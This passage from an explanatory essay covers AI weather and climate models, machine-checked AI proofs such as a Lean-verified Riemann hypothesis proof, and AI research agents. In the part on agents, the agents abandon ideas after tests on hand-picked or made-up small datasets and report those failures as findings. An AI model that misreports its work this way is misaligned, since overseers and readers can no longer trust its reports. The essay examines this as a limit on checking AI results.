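The honest forecast in the second row is best on both scores. The forecast in the third row has the right chance of a record but exaggerates the heat, and only the threshold-weighted CRPS penalizes the exaggeration. The last forecast would look excellent to anyone who checked only the record day. Both scores also include the nine other Thursdays, so a forecaster can't improve them by predicting records too often.

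Researchers usually report how much lower one system's score is than another's, as a percentage. The second forecast has a Brier score 10% lower than the first.

### AI ensembles and the records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues used these scores to evaluate forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made half a day to five days ahead. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% lower than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 21% lower.

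They also counted how often a record was hotter than every member of an ensemble, in which case the ensemble gave no warning of a temperature that high.

| | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|
| **ECMWF ensemble** | 39–45% |
| **ECMWF ensemble after statistical correction** | 9–16% |
| **WeatherNext 2** | 9–17% |
| **GenCast** | 11–21% |

On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than in any of the 50 forecasts ECMWF had made 12 hours earlier. But the AI ensembles, especially GenCast, had forecast a substantial chance of the temperature that occurred.

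The researchers fitted a standard correction to ECMWF's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, which removed most of the misses (second row of the table). The ensemble's main faults were that it ran too cool and its members were too alike, and neither shows a limit to what physical equations can forecast. Weather services often make such corrections, so their users would have missed fewer records than the first row suggests. But the correction overshot, and records happened only 0.72 times as often as the corrected probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the uncorrected ensemble and about 0.97 times for WeatherNext 2. The AI ensembles still had clearly better Brier scores than the corrected ECMWF ensemble.

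Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on forecasts of heat, cold and wind two to ten days ahead. All four beat ECMWF's ensemble on record heat and cold. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18% to 34% lower for heat and 34% to 41% lower for cold. Ten days ahead, it was 2% to 10% lower for heat and 9% to 17% lower for cold.

The AI ensembles had more trouble with wind. Two days ahead, three of the four scored 16% to 19% better than ECMWF on record wind, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and another ensemble, U-Cast, did slightly worse than ECMWF on winds far beyond the old record.

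For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over ECMWF's ensemble grew with the margin by which the record was broken, measured in standard deviations of each place's past monthly extremes. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 55% to 62% better on heat more than two standard deviations beyond the record. Only 28 readings in the whole year were that extreme, and many may have come from the same few heatwaves, so this is weak evidence that the AI ensembles do best when people need them most. ECMWF's ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times too often, so the AI ensembles gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

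Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill because people stop heeding warnings that keep turning out wrong, but it is a different skill from predicting a record. For heat, counting records broken by any margin, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain over ECMWF came from times when no record was broken, and it hardly improved on ECMWF when one was. But when cold went more than two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's error was about half of ECMWF's.

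### Which data count as the truth

One preprint found that ECMWF's ensemble underestimated the probability of record heat, and the other that it greatly overestimated the probability of extreme record heat. Part of the reason may be that they compared the forecasts with different reconstructions of the weather, which researchers use because there isn't a thermometer in every grid cell. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which comes from a newer model on a finer grid.

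The two reconstructions differ on when records happened. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the single forecasts for 2020 and showed how this affects the earlier dispute. They took the records that appear in ERA5 and measured the errors of two-day forecasts against each reconstruction.

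| | Error against ERA5 | Error against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Heat: HRES** | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| **Heat: GraphCast** | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| **Wind: HRES** | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| **Wind: GraphCast** | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

GraphCast beats HRES on heat by one measure but loses by the other, although the forecasts and the records are the same. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of measuring each model against the data closest to it, which is ERA5 for GraphCast and ECMWF's analysis for HRES. In this table, that means comparing 1.42 with 0.87, which favours HRES. As a check, they also measured both kinds of model against ECMWF's analysis, and HRES won again, as it does in the right-hand column.

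HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models on record winds, whichever reconstruction the researchers used. So the finding that single AI forecasts are less accurate than HRES on extreme wind looks solid, but the finding about temperature depends on the choice of data.

The AI ensembles have the same weakness. Measured against ERA5, the two that Wessel and colleagues tested still did better than ECMWF on record heat at noon Greenwich time, but not at midnight. Models tend to score best against the data they were trained on. When the other preprint measured three ERA5-trained ensembles against ECMWF's analysis instead, they generally did worse than ECMWF on ordinary heat records, though most did better on more extreme ones.

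Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 still had a better Brier score than ECMWF for record heat, by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. This is the most convincing evidence for the AI ensembles, because neither of them trained directly on the station data. Both kinds of model still missed many records. Between 50% and 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble.

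The main ensemble comparisons in both preprints cover only 2022, and a few large heatwaves can dominate a single year's results. Neither preprint includes tests of rainfall forecasts, and ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid. Forecasters can still conclude that AI ensembles don't generally fail on record heat. The evidence on extreme wind is mixed, and neither preprint has evidence on record floods.

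### Weather new to a place and weather new to a model

Passing these tests doesn't show that a learned model can forecast weather unlike any in its training data. A 40°C day was new to London in 2022, but the models had also learned from weather in Spain and Arizona. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in a global model's training data. Zhang and colleagues mention a likely example, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well.

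A more direct test is to remove certain weather from the training data. Sun and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on data with strong cyclones (categories 3 to 5) removed, either worldwide or from one ocean basin, and tested them on category 5 storms. The versions were about as accurate as the original on everyday weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones couldn't forecast the strongest ones accurately. When strong cyclones were missing from only one basin, the model could still forecast the strongest storms there with some skill.

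FourCastNet could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but it couldn't use what it had learned from weaker storms to forecast a violent one. Its everyday scores didn't show this weakness. FourCastNet is one older model that makes single forecasts, and an AI ensemble might do better, but nobody can tell from an ensemble's results on local heat records. Forecasting centres therefore have good reason to keep running physics-based models, even where the AI has the better record.

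### Climate projections

If an engineer uses the wrong model to decide how much rain a city's drains must carry in 2070, the error will not show up soon, as it would in a forecast for this week. By 2070, the world may also be warmer than in any year of the model's training data.

Success at forecasting weather is also weaker evidence of skill at predicting climate than it might seem. A weather model restarts every few hours from a new estimate of the atmosphere's current state, so small errors have little time to build up. If a model added a false warming of 0.001°C a day, the error after ten days would be 0.01°C, too small to notice. If nothing corrected it, the error would reach about 3.7°C after ten years.

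Developers of learned climate models therefore need other tests. They can check whether a model reproduces past decades when given the actual sea temperatures. They can also raise the sea temperatures given to the model and compare its response with that of physics-based models.

NeuralGCM, from Google, uses equations for the large-scale movement of air and a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds. In weather forecasting, Wessel and colleagues found that it beat ECMWF's ensemble on high temperatures about 1.5 km up at most of the thresholds they tried for 2020, although its lead on records could have been due to chance. To test it on climate, Kochkov and colleagues (2024), who developed it, raised the sea temperature in steps. In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, they report that the model responded much as expected to warming of 1°C or 2°C but departed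 from expectations at 4°C. They say it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

ACE2, a neural network from the Allen Institute for AI, takes sea temperature and carbon dioxide as inputs. In *ACE2* (2025), Watt-Meyer and colleagues report that it reproduced global temperature trends over the past 80 years. But when they changed the sea temperature or the carbon dioxide separately, its responses were not entirely realistic. The two have risen together for decades, so their effects are hard to separate using historical data alone. A model trained only on that data can match past temperatures while misrepresenting how much each input contributed, and that error would affect its forecasts in a future where the two no longer rise together.

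Physics-based simulations can provide training data for climates with no historical record. In *ACE2-SOM* (2024), Clark and colleagues connected ACE2 to a simple ocean model and trained it on simulations of settled climates with one, two and four times a baseline level of carbon dioxide. In a settled climate at three times the baseline, which it had not trained on, it closely matched the physics-based model, including on extreme rainfall. But it could not realistically simulate a sudden change from one climate to another. When they quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly, the simulated atmosphere warmed too fast and violated conservation of energy.

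An engineer can learn something from such a model if she remembers that its developers compared it with a particular physics-based model. A close match shows that it imitates that model, including any errors in predicting future rainfall, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence that either is right.

Physics-based climate models have a modest track record. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Fourteen were consistent with observed temperatures, after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on climate. No learned climate model is old enough for such a test, and this test covered only global temperature, not rain in a particular city.

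Learned climate models are most useful where speed matters and the climate lies within the range they were trained on. One of them, ACE2, can simulate about 1,500 years in a day. Suppose an engineer designing storm drains needs to know how large a once-in-500-years storm would be in a climate 2°C warmer. A hundred simulated years are too few for a good estimate, but 10,000 might be enough. She should ask whether the model was trained on a climate that warm, and have a physics-based model rerun some of the worst storms before she sizes the drains.

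## Whether scientific results can be checked without following the reasoning

Scientists can check many results soon after they appear, even without knowing how they were reached. If an opaque program suggests 50 chemicals that might kill a bacterium, a laboratory can test all 50 within a month. Some results take much longer to check, such as a rainfall forecast for 2070, which nobody can check until that year.

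Philosophers distinguish discovery, which is how scientists come by an idea, from justification, which is the support they have for it. Duede, who denied that test accuracy alone justifies relying on deep learning, argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that an opaque system can safely guide discovery, because its outputs then only direct scientists' attention to promising hypotheses. Opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat an output as knowledge in its own right.

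Suppose a program picks 50 chemicals from a list of 10,000, and a laboratory tests them and finds that 8 work. The experiment is evidence for those 8, whatever the program's reasoning was. But the laboratory has no evidence of its own about the 9,950 chemicals it didn't test, so anyone who concludes that they don't work is relying on the program. Researchers can also start treating an output as evidence without testing it, as when they build on AlphaFold2 predictions that no one has confirmed.

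In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti sets two conditions for human control over an automated step in research. The step must respond to the standards of the field (tracking), and at least one scientist must be able to explain in the field's terms how the outcome came about (tracing). The polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA, meets both conditions, but a program that detects cancer from a non-medical mark on the image meets neither, however well it scores in tests.

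Humphreys feared that machine learning would push people out of science, because nobody can translate what a network has learned into terms a scientist would recognise. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, since scientists still control other important parts of these systems. He treats control as a matter of degree and claims only that it makes bad results easier to spot.

### How a computer checks a proof

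Mathematics is the best case for accepting a result without following the reasoning, because a computer can check whether a proof follows from the axioms.

Mathematicians who check proofs by computer mostly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean has a large elaborator, which translates what a person or an AI has written into a very simple formal language, and a small kernel, which checks the translation step by step.

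For example, someone might want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She calls the numbers 2*k* and 2*m*, and claims that their sum is twice (*k* + *m*). The kernel checks that the rule she cites turns 2*k* + 2*m* into 2(*k* + *m*), and that this fits the definition of an even number. If she had written (*k* + *m* + 1) instead, the kernel would reject the proof. A hard theorem may need millions of such steps, but the kernel checks each one in the same way.

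In November 2026, this method settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open since 1859. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he said he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

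A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
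- Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using more than one checker matters because checkers can have faults too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that briefly let through a false disproof of another conjecture in the summer of 2026. A checker written by someone else in a different language is unlikely to have the same bug, so agreement between the two is strong evidence that a proof is valid.

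An opaque system had helped to find the proof, but people did not have to trust that system, because the kernel that checked the proof is a small, conventional program that people can read. Hardwig's chain of appeals to authority ends here with people who understand the checker, even if none of them understands the proof.

### What the checker leaves open

A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An AI might write it in Lean as the claim that for every even number *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, if both are prime, they add up to *n*. This claim is trivially true, although it looks like the conjecture. If *p* is 4, which isn't prime, the condition is never met, so *p* and *q* don't have to add up to *n*. Lean would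 accept a very short proof of this claim, but that proof would not settle Goldbach's conjecture.

This problem did not arise for the Riemann proof because other people had already written the statement. A result in a new area may need new definitions, and if the AI writes those as well, someone has to read them carefully, though that is still far less work than reading 17 million lines.

The code may also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids, and presented it in a paper and a computer-checked proof in Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models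 may have found two different proofs. But if the proofs differ, a mathematician who studies the paper isn't studying the proof that the computer checked.

A proof checker such as Lean also does not test whether a result is new, so it would accept a correct copy of an existing solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found existing solutions that the list's owner had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

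Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is true, according to Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

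### 722 manuscripts in one day

Many AI results come without a machine-checked proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

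OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof and in one only to correct an old citation. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because OpenAI found the problems itself within a day, when outside experts had hardly begun to read. The company also chose which results to publish, so even a low error rate among them wouldn't show how often the model's proofs are right.

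The result that experts examined most closely was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis says that the zeros all have a real part of 1/2. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and a second gave a weaker limit of 11/12. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that number theorists had worked through the proof and found a surprising combination of well-known ideas. One of them, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, said in October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it (relayed by kwnorton, in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*).

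A month later, the machine-checked proof of the full hypothesis confirmed both limits, because zeros at 1/2 can't be above 7/8 or 11/12. It would have confirmed them even if both October arguments had been wrong. So mathematicians can now be sure of the limits without having finished checking how OpenAI's model reached them.

Other results are harder to check. The release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result simplifies his own work, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof yet. 72news.ru reported that nobody had verified it by late November. If the proof is wrong, any theorems Kim builds on it may be wrong too.

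Outsiders cannot check a proof that is kept secret. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee's approval might be good evidence, but everyone else would be relying on the word of five people, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can check the Riemann proof.

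### Two papers that the experts rejected

Empirical research has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. A computer can check that a program runs and that the numbers in a table match the data, but it can't check that the experiment answered the question or that the data were suited to that question.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and work through long tasks, could do research that experts would accept. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers about AI that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as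 if reviewing them for NeurIPS.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were well placed to judge what would count as an answer. The agents proposed ideas much like the reviewers' own but abandoned them after tests on small datasets, which the agents had picked by hand or made up. The agents then reported these failures as findings. To someone who hasn't worked on the question, "we tried this and it didn't work" can look like a useful result.

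Testing a scientific result may not be enough to check it without following the reasoning, because a small test can miss a real improvement. Suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%. If an agent tries the old and new methods on separate sets of 40 questions, the expected scores are 28 and 30, but chance typically moves the gap between them by about 4 questions, or 10 percentage points. The agent could easily find no improvement. With 4,000 questions for each method, chance would typically move the gap by only about 1 percentage point, and the improvement would be clear.

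Yet outsiders without unusual expertise could have found enough of the faults to reject these two papers. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. The original authors' knowledge would probably matter more in judging a better paper with a less obvious flaw.

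Ordinary peer review is a much weaker check than this. Reviewers may have only a few hours and little experience of the topic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues add that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Such unreliable review makes it easy for a company to mislead people by announcing its AI's successes and not mentioning the failures. If the AI produces 20 bad papers and each has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

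The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were grading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but stronger models have been released since.

### When results arrive faster than experts can check them

Experts can protect a field from bad results only if they have time to check them. Suppose AI systems in some field produce 100 results a month, 5% of them are wrong, and experts can check 20 a month. In a second version of the field, computers check 42 of every 100 results as they appear, roughly the share of OpenAI's main results that had Lean proofs, and experts work through the rest.

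| After one year | Experts check everything | Computers check 42% |
|---|---|---|
| **Results produced** | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| **Still unchecked** | 960 | 456 |
| **Wrong results among those** | 48 | about 23 |
| **Waiting time for a new result** | 4 years | almost 2 years |

The backlog grows every month in both columns. Few researchers will wait years to use a result, so they will build on unchecked ones. If a new result depends on ten unchecked results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts show how a single mistake can spread.

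Experts could reduce the damage by first checking the results that the most other results depend on. They could also check a random sample to measure the system's error rate. If they found 1 error in 20 results, the true rate could be between almost zero and about 25%. If they had found 12 errors in 240 after a year, the range would narrow to roughly 3% to 9%. Readers would then know how far to trust the 960 unchecked results, but not which of them were wrong.

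In mathematics, AI may clear the backlog of unchecked proofs that it creates. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The company had expected the job to take years (TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Computers can't check work in an area until its basic theory has been translated into Lean, but AI is starting to do that too. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how a company's agents translated a standard reference work of about 7,650 pages. Mathematicians might soon have hundreds of theorems that are certainly true but that no one has had time to understand.

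Other sciences have no such prospect, and their reviewers already miss errors that take a minute to find. An audit published in *The Lancet* and reported by Retraction Watch found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. Reviewers who miss made-up references probably miss badly chosen data too.

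### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Checking each result wouldn't reveal whether scientists were neglecting other questions. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI could leave scientists producing more while understanding less. They based this view on roughly 100 papers, books and other publications on how scientists hope to use AI (HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*).

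Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something because an AI system can predict it. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. A psychologist who replaces human subjects with a language model, for example, may stop asking about behaviour that the model can't imitate. And scientists may think a system is neutral, although it reflects the data and choices that went into it. The warning is plausible, but Messeri and Crockett didn't measure how many scientists have these illusions, or whether AI makes them more common than older tools did.

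*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted, provides some evidence on the second illusion. It analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and compared researchers who used AI with those who didn't. AI users published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a narrower range of topics and concentrated on areas with the most data. It also led to less follow-on work in which scientists engaged with one another's results.

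Both findings can be true at once. Suppose ten laboratories each study a different disease and publish two papers a year. Six of them switch to a single disease with excellent data, where AI lets each publish six papers a year. The annual total rises from 20 papers to 44, while the number of diseases under study falls from ten to five. Each laboratory that switched has tripled its output, so none has a reason to go back.

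The figures for individual researchers don't show that AI caused their success. Scientists who adopt new tools early may already be more ambitious or better funded, and they may work in fields that publish and cite more. The data cover several eras of AI, so most of the papers are weak evidence about today's language models. The narrowing of research topics is harder to explain by ambition alone, but scientists also crowd into fields that are making progress, with or without AI.

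A narrower focus can help with the backlog, because laboratories that study the same disease can check one another's results. They will catch fewer errors if they all use the same data and similar programs, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. The greater harm may come later, since AI works best where someone has already collected plenty of data. AlphaFold2 learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. If fewer scientists do such slow work in neglected fields, future systems will have little data to learn from in those fields.
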